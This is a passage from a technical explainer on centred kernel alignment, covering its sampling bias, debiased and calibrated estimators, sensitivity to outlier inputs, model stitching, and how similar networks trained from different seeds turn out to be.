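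Real activations are not Gaussian noise, and their bias is usually smaller than p/(n+p). Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for any pair of representations. If the inputs of one network are shuffled, so that its row for one picture sits opposite the other network's row for a different picture, the average score over all shuffles is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(K)\,\mathrm{PR}(L)}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}(K) = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,K)^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F^2}$$

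where K and L are the centred Gram matrices. PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the activations effectively use. If the variance is spread evenly over 20 directions, PR is 20, however many units the layer has. Two such layers would average 20/255, or about 0.08, on 256 shuffled inputs. This also explains an odd result in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), where adding random noise to a language model's representation raised its CKA with another model. Noise spreads the variance over more directions.

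The four pictures of cats and dogs from the last section are an extreme case. PR is 20²/272 = 1.47 for both networks, so shuffling the pictures would give an average score of 1.47/3 = 0.49. The actual score was 0.47, so the four pictures, as a sample, are no evidence that the networks are alike. With a thousand pictures of each of the four kinds, all producing the same activations as the originals, the score would still be 0.47, but the shuffled average would fall to 0.0004.

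This bias generally raises scores, so a shortage of inputs is unlikely to explain a low score. It is much more likely to hide differences, and it can make wide layers look more similar to each other than narrow layers do.

### Leaving out self-comparisons

The obvious remedy is to drop the diagonals. That isn't quite enough, because centring subtracts averages that also mix each input with itself. Song and colleagues published an estimator of HSIC in 2012 that deals with both problems:

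$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K\tilde L\,\mathbf{1}}{n-2} + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

Here K̃ and L̃ are the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The first term compares pairs of different inputs, and the other two do the centring. Together, the three terms average over products of matrix entries taken from groups of distinct inputs. Using this estimator for all three HSIC values in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1.

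For the four pictures, the terms in the bracket are 28, −100 and 66.7, which add up to −5.3. Comparing either network with itself gives 138.7, so debiased CKA is −0.04. With only four inputs, this number means very little. Shi and colleagues show that over shuffled pairings debiased CKA averages exactly 0, with a mean square of 2/(n(n − 3)). The correction therefore removes the bias, but the score is still noisy, with a typical size by chance of 0.71 for four inputs and 0.0014 for a thousand.

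Debiasing can change a study's conclusions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compares image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Standard CKA suggested substantial similarity between the classifiers and several brain regions, but shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures lowered the scores only slightly. Debiased CKA was near zero for shuffled data and for random numbers. For the correctly ordered scans, it was small but positive in some regions. It also reproduced a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas resemble a classifier's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers.

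For large collections of inputs, a researcher can compute HSIC in batches and average the results before taking the ratio that gives CKA. Averaging the batches' CKA scores instead would not remove the bias that comes from taking a ratio of noisy numbers.

### When the units are a sample too

Electrodes in a brain pick up only a few of its neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low. Its denominator compares each network with itself, so every sampled unit meets itself there and inflates the total. The numerator has no such excess, because the two networks' units are different. The expected score is roughly

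$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_1-1}{p_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_2-1}{p_2}\right)}}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of sampled units and γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the full representations. Take two samples of 200 units from populations that code the same 300 directions equally strongly. The true CKA is 1, but the formula gives 0.40.

Chun and colleagues' estimator also leaves out pairs that match a unit with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys by splitting the electrodes in one brain area into two groups, which should score about 1 when compared. The older estimators scored well below that, while the new one came close even with few electrodes. When comparing the two monkeys, it gave about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, and about 0.3 for IT, a late one.

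Researchers can usually read every unit in an artificial network, so they don't need this correction to compare two particular layers. It becomes relevant if they keep only some units to save memory, or if they want to know whether two training procedures would produce the same representation at unlimited width, since each finite layer is then a sample from an infinitely wide one.

Some bias remains even after both corrections. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no estimator that is unbiased in every case. In their counterexample, every unit in one network follows the same pattern over the inputs. Each unit sampled from the other network follows that pattern with probability q, and otherwise a second, uncorrelated pattern. The true CKA is q/√(2q² − 2q + 1). A sample provides information about q only through the number of its units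 that follow the first pattern. That number has a binomial distribution, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in q. The true CKA is not a polynomial in q, so no estimator's expected value can equal it over any range of q.

The squared centred kernel distance (CKD) does have an unbiased estimator. It uses the same ingredients as CKA without the division:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(K,K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$$

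Each Gram matrix is first divided by its number of units, and HSIC here is an average over pairs of inputs. Since a sum of unbiased estimates is unbiased, correcting the three terms separately is enough. Xiong and colleagues also bound the variance of the resulting estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var} \le C\left[\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\right], \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}$$

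The constant C depends on how extreme the activations of single units can be. The rate does not depend on the complexity of the inputs, so photographs do not necessarily require much larger samples than simple patterns.

Reducing ε substantially takes more inputs and more units. With 100 inputs and 100 units from each network, ε is 0.03. Raising the inputs to 10,000 only lowers it to 0.0201, whereas 200 inputs and 200 units give 0.015. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the two numbers about equal. When the representations clearly differ, the variance falls in proportion to ε, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many inputs and units. When they are identical, the variance falls in proportion to ε², and doubling both is enough. The bound can't be used to set a minimum sample size, because Xiong and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible C. They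 suggest estimating the actual uncertainty by repeatedly resampling inputs and units.

CKD cannot simply replace CKA, because it depends on the size of the activations. If the four pictures are treated as the whole population, the squared distance between the cat and dog networks is 4.5. Doubling every activation in both networks would raise it to 72 and leave CKA at 0.47. The guarantee also does not apply to CKA, whose variance changed with the numbers of inputs and units in quite different ways across settings in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

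### Finding the zero point

Shuffling gives any similarity score a practical zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a calibration procedure. They shuffle the pairing of inputs 200 times, recompute the score each time, and take a threshold τ that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

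$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.56 if it is 0.1. A perfect score stays at 1.

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Comparing more layers makes a high score by luck more likely. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search after each shuffle and calibrate the maximum score.

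They applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known claim by Huh and colleagues that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even when one model is trained on images and the other on text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Some layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs, a ratio at which the bias is severe.

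After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. SVCCA and Procrustes distance, which compares two representations after rotating one to fit the other, also lost their upward trends. Neighbour overlap, which counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other, kept its trend, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The results still support the claim that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but they show no matching agreement on how far apart those neighbours are.

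*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calibration and argues that the convergence is not purely local. It compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs, and finds that more capable models share more links. Agreement weakens when the links must also have similar lengths. However, Shi and colleagues point out that a spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the shared links in their vision and language models, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the neighbour comparison.

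Shi and colleagues also dispute the conclusion about CKA. The threshold for a maximum over layers tends to depend on the layers with the most effective directions, which may not be the layers that produced the high score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model's is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.35. The raw score rises, but the calibrated score falls from 0.33 to 0.23. Something like this happened with the LLaMA-1 language models, where calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, calibration did not change the trend's sign. Calibration therefore undermines the original CKA evidence for convergence but does not show that convergence is absent.

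Untrained networks provide a different baseline. Shuffling destroys every link between the two representations, but two networks with random weights still receive the same pictures, and similar pictures tend to produce similar activations. In a very wide layer of random units, each Gram entry is an average over so many units that the particular weights hardly matter, so two such layers with weights from the same distribution approach a CKA of 1 without any training. Debiasing doesn't remove this similarity, because it is real and not an effect of the limited number of inputs. Researchers therefore have to compare a score with that of the same architecture before training if they want to attribute it to training.

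### Choosing the inputs and the layer

Even without estimation error, the choice of inputs can change the score. The cat and dog networks score 0.47 on a balanced mixture of day and night pictures. On daytime pictures alone, the time unit is constant in both networks, so only the animal unit varies and the score is 1.

Mixed collections can also overstate similarity. If most of the variation in a layer is between classes, two networks that separate the classes in the same way can score highly while disagreeing about the images within each class. Computing CKA within single classes would expose this. Training images may strengthen the effect, because a network that has fitted its labels tends to represent images with the same label similarly. Test images show how the networks arrange inputs whose labels they never saw, and images from another source show whether the agreement extends beyond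 that dataset. Xiong and colleagues found that the variance of their distance estimate shrank at a similar rate on held-out ImageNet photographs and on images of objects on white backgrounds. That result concerns how hard the distance is to estimate, and doesn't show that two networks are equally similar on every kind of image.

The choice of layer matters just as much. The two XOR networks from the first section score 0.04 on their hidden activations and 1 on their outputs, because their outputs are identical on all four inputs. Any two accurate classifiers produce similar outputs on the images they both get right, so a high score on outputs is weak evidence that they work the same way internally. The score also depends on where in the layer the activations are taken. The XOR networks' hidden activations score 0 if they are taken before ReLU.

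In image networks, the score also depends on how one treats the many layers that apply the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. One can flatten such a layer, treating each channel at each position as a separate unit, or pool it by averaging each channel over all positions. Suppose one image has a spot on the left, a second has a spot on the right and a third has no spot. One network's channel responds wherever the spot is, giving activations of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) at the two positions. Another network's channel responds at the left position whichever side the spot is on, giving (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The two layers have a CKA of 0.32 when flattened. Pooling reduces both sets of activations to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which raises the score to 1.

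Flattening also makes the sampling bias worse. The CIFAR-10 layer from the last section has 98,304 activations per image when flattened but only 96 when pooled. For unrelated Gaussian activations and 10,000 images, the formula gives a score of 0.91 for the flattened layer and 0.01 for the pooled one. Some researchers instead treat every position in every image as a separate input. This increases n, but positions in the same image are not independent, so a shuffled baseline has to shuffle whole images, not individual positions.

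### What to report with a low score

Suppose a study reports a CKA of 0.3 between two independently trained networks. To interpret it, readers need the number of inputs, the number of units, the estimator and the score for shuffled inputs. A shuffled score of 0.28 would mean the networks are barely distinguishable from unrelated ones on this evidence, while 0.01 would mean they share some structure but still differ a good deal.

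The study should also report the source of the inputs, which layer it used, whether it read the activations before or after the nonlinearity, and how it treated spatial positions. If it searched over layers, it should report and calibrate the search. Repeating the calculation on fresh samples of inputs shows how much of the gap between two scores is noise, and repeating it on networks trained from more seeds shows whether the original pair is typical.

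Interpreting a low score also requires an upper reference. Chun and colleagues' comparison of two groups of electrodes in one brain area suggests splitting a single layer's units at random and computing CKA between the halves. A score of 0.3 between different networks is much less striking if two halves of the same layer reach only 0.5 than if they reach 0.95.

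## Changes in a network that CKA exaggerates or misses

Even with enough inputs to remove sampling error, CKA can mislead because it gives so much weight to directions with high variance. It can be close to 0 for two networks that agree on almost everything, or close to 1 between a network and a version of it that has lost much of its information.

### How a few inputs can lower the score

Network A from the earlier example codes the animal at strength 2 and the time of day at strength 1. We can run it on 4,000 pictures, 1,000 of each kind, before and after adding a third unit that outputs 0 for every picture except one. The new unit has a weight of zero in the next layer, so it cannot change the network's output. If its activation for that one picture is 100, CKA between the old and new representations is 0.86. At an activation of 200, CKA is 0.38, and at 500 it is 0.07.

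An activation of 500 adds about 250,000 to that picture's diagonal entry in the Gram matrix, while every other picture's diagonal entry is 5. CKA's denominator squares the entries, so this one contributes more than the other 16 million combined, and the old matrix has no comparably large entry to match it. To have this effect, an outlier among n inputs must lie very roughly √n times as far from the centre as a typical input.

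Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out the general case. Suppose a share f of the inputs stays in place while the rest all move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the new representation comes to contain only one pattern of any size, which is whether an input moved. Call this pattern u, centred and scaled to length 1, and let K be the original centred Gram matrix. Then

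$$\mathrm{CKA} \;\to\; \frac{u^\top K u}{\lVert K\rVert_F} \;=\; \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(K)}$$

where x stands for the centred activation vectors, m is the average of those that stayed in place, and PR is the participation ratio from the last section. The score therefore depends on how much of the original variance already followed the pattern u. In network A, moving all the dogs further from the cats never takes the score below 0.97, because the animal was already the dominant pattern. Moving the day pictures away from the night pictures takes it down to 0.24.

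Moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, because centring removes any shift shared by all inputs. When one input moves, f is 1/n, and if that input is at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is √PR/(n − 1). With 10,000 inputs and a PR of 20, the limit is 0.0004, which is exactly the average score the two representations would get if the inputs of one were shuffled.

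Davari and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. They moved all of one cube's points together, without changing their positions relative to each other. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2 (the formula gives a limit of about 0.11). CKA with an RBF kernel fell in the same way, except at a bandwidth so small that the score carries little information.

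They then took the last hidden layer of a small CIFAR-10 classifier, where a linear classifier could separate the classes with about 91% accuracy. Moving one class without crossing any boundary between classes brought CKA close to 0, yet a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to be moved much further.

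In their last experiment, Davari and colleagues used gradient descent to find the changes. They retrained a classifier with one loss term that kept its outputs close to the original ones and another that pushed the CKA between its layers towards chosen values. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4% when they trained for the lowest possible similarity between all layers, and to 85.5% when they trained for the highest. Training could also make the table of layer similarities form a picture of a Christmas tree, again with 85.5% accuracy. In the high-similarity network, part of one class had moved far away from everything else in the last hidden layer, although neither loss term specified this change.

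Ordinary training is not designed to manipulate CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues accept that some of these changes may never arise in many applications. They urge most caution with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet. Comparing two networks that differ only in their random seed is safer. But dominant inputs also appear in networks that nobody has tampered with.

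### Dominant inputs in ordinary networks

In 2020, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* reported that very wide or deep image classifiers contain long runs of consecutive layers with high CKA between them. These runs look like solid blocks on a chart of the similarities between all layers, so the pattern is called block structure. Within a block, each layer's first principal component accounts for a large share of its variance, and this component is similar across layers. As that share approaches 100% in two layers, the CKA between them approaches the squared correlation between their first components.

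In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the component to a small group of images. A few test images had values along it that were orders of magnitude above the median. In one 164-layer network, the images with these extreme values all had blue backgrounds, while in a second network with the same design but a different seed, they had white backgrounds. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, and plain white images had much less effect. In the second network, the effects of blue and white were reversed.

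Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the blocks in all three training runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. The blocks had therefore made layers within a network look more alike than they were for most images. Between networks trained from different seeds, the same few images make the networks look less alike than they are for most images. For example, if two networks share 20 identical directions of equal variance, and each also has one direction of its own that accounts for half of its variance, their CKA is only 0.05.

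The blocks also appeared with other kernels, although the linear kernel produced the strongest ones. Nguyen and colleagues removed them by adding a training penalty whenever a layer's first principal component explained more than 20% of the variance. Accuracy did not suffer, and different training runs produced more similar representations. So at least part of the dissimilarity between the original runs came from a feature that the networks did not need.

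That dissimilarity is real, because one network responds very strongly to blue backgrounds and the other doesn't, but it is much narrower than a low CKA score suggests. It also arises mainly in networks that are large for the amount of training data. Small networks had no blocks when trained on CIFAR-10, but developed them on smaller datasets. Anyone who suspects the problem can recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest activations.

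### Inputs with a symmetry

A low score can also arise without any outliers. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider inputs on a circle, such as compass directions, and four ReLU units whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If the units prefer north, east, south and west, each of those four inputs activates one unit, and the inner product of any two of their activation vectors is 0. If all the preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, each of the same inputs activates two units at 0.71 and shares one of them with each neighbour, so the activation vectors of neighbouring inputs have an inner product of 0.5.

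A linear readout recovers the direction perfectly in both cases, yet the CKA between the two arrangements is 0.82 on those four inputs. It is 0.94 over the whole circle, so the choice of test inputs can exaggerate the difference.

Trained networks behave the same way. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. Each network's units settled at an arbitrary offset around the circle. Among networks with 15 active units, CKA fell as the difference in offset grew (correlation −0.91). The offset had no clear relationship to how well a network reproduced the images (correlation 0.03).

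Adding units weakens the effect. If each unit responds to half the circle and the number of units n is a multiple of four, the normalised inner product of two inputs varies with the offset by at most (2/n)tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for 4 units and 0.025 for 16. The effect can still occur in wide layers, though. In some experiments, noisy gradient descent aligned 15 units along just four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

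Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call this a confound but stress that it is not always a flaw. A code with one unit per direction differs from a code that mixes them, and some researchers want to detect that difference. The two codes are interchangeable only for tasks in which all directions are equivalent. Object recognition probably isn't such a task, since most photographs have a right way up, so this result is a weaker objection to comparing ordinary image classifiers with CKA.

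### Lost information that barely lowers the score

To find misleadingly high similarity scores, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much information they could delete from a network before each measure detected the loss. They used BERT, an early language model with 768 units per layer, and removed the principal components of a layer one by one, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to distinguish positive sentences from negative ones. They counted the damage as detected once the measured distance between the damaged and original layers exceeded the distance between the original layer and the same layer of a BERT trained from another seed.

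They compared CKA with projection-weighted CCA and Procrustes distance. For Procrustes distance, they first scaled both representations to the same overall size, then took the squared distance that remained after rotating one to fit the other. For the last layer, the results were:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier's accuracy by then (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
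| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the usable information about sentiment had gone before CKA registered a change. The reason is visible in the formula. A layer and its truncated copy have the same patterns over the inputs, so CKA between them simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

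where k is the number of components left and λᵢ is the variance of component i. Suppose the variances fall off as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Keeping 23 of the 768 components discards almost half of the total variance but leaves CKA at 0.99. The corresponding quantity for Procrustes distance has plain variances in place of the squares, and it drops to 0.72.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether each measure tracks differences in what networks can do. Within a collection of BERT representations, they measured the distance from the most accurate one to each of the others. The table gives the rank correlation between that distance and the gap in accuracy, so 1 would mean that the measure ranks the representations in exactly the same order as the accuracy gap does.

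| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences built to defeat a shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
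| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA performs well here when the layer varies and poorly when components are missing. Its defenders can point out that training doesn't delete small components one by one, and that CKA gives them little weight by design. Sensitivity to small components also has a drawback. Ding and colleagues found that projection-weighted CCA rated layer 7 in two BERTs with different random seeds as further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same network.

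The rows in which only seeds vary are more troubling for the inference about training, which concerns networks that differ only in their seeds. None of the measures did well when both seeds changed. Among 100 image classifiers trained from different seeds, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. A low similarity score between two such networks is therefore a poor guide to whether they will behave differently on unusual inputs.

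CKA can also be high between networks with very different abilities. Davari and colleagues compared a normal CIFAR-10 classifier with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers scored fairly high in both comparisons, although their filters looked nothing alike and were not equally useful. The untrained baseline from the last section guards against taking such scores as evidence of similar abilities.

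### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers join the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another, freeze both parts, and train a small layer between them. In image classifiers, this layer is usually a linear map that applies the same weights at every position. The stitching penalty is the joined network's error minus the error of the network that supplied the upper layers.

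Stitching can disagree with CKA, as the cat and dog networks show. A and B have a CKA of 0.47, but a stitching layer can convert A's activations into B's exactly, so the stitching penalty is zero. A and C have a CKA of 0.97, but C codes only the animal, so its lower layers can't supply the information A's upper layers need if the task involves the time of day.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found many disagreements of the first type. On CIFAR-10, they stitched a normally trained classifier to one whose features came from self-supervised training, which uses no labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points. Networks of the same design trained from different seeds could also be stitched at every layer with little penalty. The penalty was high when the lower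 half was untrained, especially when the join came late in the network, so the stitching layer wasn't learning the task by itself.

Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. When Bansal and colleagues plugged the lower layers of a wide network into a narrower one, the narrower one improved, but the reverse did not work. CKA between networks at a quarter and at twice the normal width was 0.7 to 0.9, but it cannot show which is better because it is symmetric.

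"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" calls two networks stitching-connected if they can be joined at every layer with low loss, and conjectures that almost all networks produced by the same SGD procedure are connected in this way. Replacing one network's layers with the other's, one at a time, gives a series of working networks leading from the first to the second. The series is not a continuous path through the loss landscape, so there could still be a loss barrier between the two networks.

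Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed. By comparison, stitching layers between independently trained networks produced activations whose average CKA with the receiving network's own was 0.92 for one design and 0.88 for another. In a separate experiment, they trained a stitching layer on its task and found that CKA fell as performance improved.

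These results show that low CKA does not imply incompatibility, but high similarity is better evidence of compatibility. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment to bound the error after stitching. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. Stitching was more likely to work when a permitted map could reconstruct each representation from the other more accurately, and almost certain to work when reconstruction was near-perfect. But it also often worked when reconstruction was poor, because a task needs only some of the information in a layer.

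### What stitching misses

A stitched network may succeed for the wrong reason. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that they could join layers at very different depths of small image classifiers and still get high accuracy, as long as the layer supplying the activations came later in its network than the layer it replaced. They suspected that the stitching layer was finding activations that produced the right answers but differed from those the upper layers normally receive.

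Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this on ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they checked which layer a measure rated as most similar. This should be the layer itself within one network, and the layer at the same depth between two networks of the same design. They also included direct matching, which fits a linear map from one set of activations to the other without using the labels and measures the remaining error.

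| Measure | Same layer, one ResNet | Same depth, two ResNets | Same depth, two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 13% | 8% |
| Stitching trained on the task | 64% | 35% | 10% |

In over a third of cases, task-trained stitching rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to activations unlike any that the upper layers normally receive. CKA did best in both comparisons between networks, while Procrustes distance, which had done well in Ding and colleagues' tests, did badly. All the measures performed poorly on transformers.

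Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched models trained on other tasks and other kinds of data into image classifiers. Even clustered random noise worked. If the clusters correspond to the classes, a linear map can send each cluster to a place where the upper layers classify it correctly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such misleading results to the fact that ordinary stitching doesn't account for which input changes each model is invariant to. A low stitching penalty therefore can't prove that a low CKA score exaggerated the difference between two networks.

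### Checking a low score

The first step of the inference holds when there are enough inputs. A low CKA score then reflects a real difference in how two networks arrange those inputs, because identical arrangements score 1. But the difference may involve only a few inputs, one strong direction or an arbitrary offset, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these from a thorough reorganisation. Misleadingly high scores don't affect this step, because they can only hide differences, but they make a high score weak evidence that two training runs found the same solution.

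Recent work does not offer a single replacement for CKA. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used ReSi, a benchmark with 14 network designs, seven datasets and ten seeds for each combination. In tests of whether a measure tracks differences between networks' predictions, CKA's rank correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.52, depending on the design and dataset. The paper's variant of CKA did better in some settings and worse in others.

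*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that researchers should worry less about which measure they use and more about what they compare. It applied CKA, Procrustes distance and representational similarity analysis to 27 audio representations. The three measures ranked the representations similarly, largely because they all separated trained models from control representations. They agreed much less without the controls, and CKA shifted the rankings of some models the most.

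Almudévar and Ortega recommend first deciding which transformations count as harmless, then measuring how well those transformations convert one representation into the other. They insist on testing both directions, which would reveal that network C has lost the time of day. In fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the result for rotation with uniform scaling (R² = 0.937), so a low score can be taken to mean that no rotation and uniform scaling will make the representations match. If any linear map is acceptable, regression is the better tool.

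Another option is to check CKA against a measure with different weaknesses. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) did this to test whether a link between networks' robustness and their similarity was an artefact of CKA, and the other measures gave results consistent with CKA's. One of them was Jaccard similarity, a version of the neighbour overlap from the last section. For each input, it divides the number of neighbours that the two networks share by the number that appear in either network's nearest ten. If six of the ten are the same, the result is 6/14, or 0.43. One extreme input hardly affects the average, and neither does moving a well-separated group further away. But the measure also ignores how the groups are placed relative to one another, which CKA takes into account.

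Together, these checks can narrow down what a low CKA score means. If the score rises sharply when the inputs with the largest activations are left out, those inputs caused the low score. If CKA is low but inputs mostly have the same neighbours in both networks, the networks probably differ in how they place or scale whole groups of inputs. If CKA stays low without the dominant inputs, Procrustes distance is large and the neighbours differ too, even against shuffled and same-layer baselines, then the networks arrange their inputs differently in a broad sense, and the first step holds.

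## How similar networks trained from different random seeds turn out to be

The first comparisons of networks trained from different seeds looked at individual units and found limited overlap. In 2015, Li and colleagues paired the units of two networks to maximise the total correlation between partners. They found groups of units with overlapping functions, which the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes as partial convergence. In 2018, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of units in each network so that linear combinations of either set could approximate every unit in the other within some tolerance. In intermediate layers, the largest such sets were very small.

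Methods like these can miss agreement that is spread over many units. Suppose a layer has 512 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and another network's layer is a random rotation of it. Linear CKA is 1, but a typical unit's best match in the other network has a correlation of only about 0.14.

Allowing linear combinations solves that problem, but a strict tolerance creates another. Suppose two networks share ten strong directions, each with 8% of the variance, and each network spreads the other 20% over 100 weak directions of its own. If every unit also gets 80% of its variance from the strong directions and 20% from the weak ones, linear combinations of one network's units can reproduce only 80% of the variance of any unit in the other. A tolerance of 10% would match no units at all, even though linear CKA would be 0.99.

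### Matching layers across ten networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test of whether a measure can detect what networks trained from different random seeds have in common. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network, according to the measure, was the one at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the other nine would succeed about 11% of the time.

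| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 times the median distance | 99.3%, 99.1% and 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, two ways of averaging | 9.9% and 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, two ways of averaging | 1.4% and 10.6% |

HSIC is CKA without the final division, so a layer with large activations can score highest against every other layer. CCA probably failed because the layers have very different widths. For unrelated layers, the average squared CCA correlation is about p/n, where p is the number of units in the wider layer and n is the number of images. The first layers of these networks have 16,384 activations per image, so this average is 0.33 on the 50,000 training images. Between two layers of 64 units, it is about 0.001. CCA therefore tends to give the widest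 layers the highest scores, whichever layer they are compared with.

A second experiment fits this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformer translation networks, whose layers all have the same width, and compared them on 75,804 words and word fragments. Mean squared CCA correlation identified the matching layer out of 12 in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on where in the layer they read the activations. Linear CKA did so in 74% to 96%. Linear CKA's large advantage over CCA is therefore specific to the convolutional networks. Balogh and Jelasity found that linear CKA does much worse on vision transformers.

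A perfect result on this test means only that the right layer scored higher than the others, so the scores could still be low.

### What the networks share

To find out why a score was high, Kornblith and colleagues multiplied each eigenvector of one network's Gram matrix by the other network's Gram matrix. In the example with four pictures, the cat-or-dog pattern has eigenvalue 16 in network A. Multiplying it by B's Gram matrix returns the same pattern at 4 times its length, so B has the pattern too, but more weakly. The result would be zero if B lacked the pattern, and would point in a different direction if B had it only as part of another pattern.

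In two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from different seeds, only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues were similar in length and direction. In every layer, the networks shared far fewer dimensions than the layer had units. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, they shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

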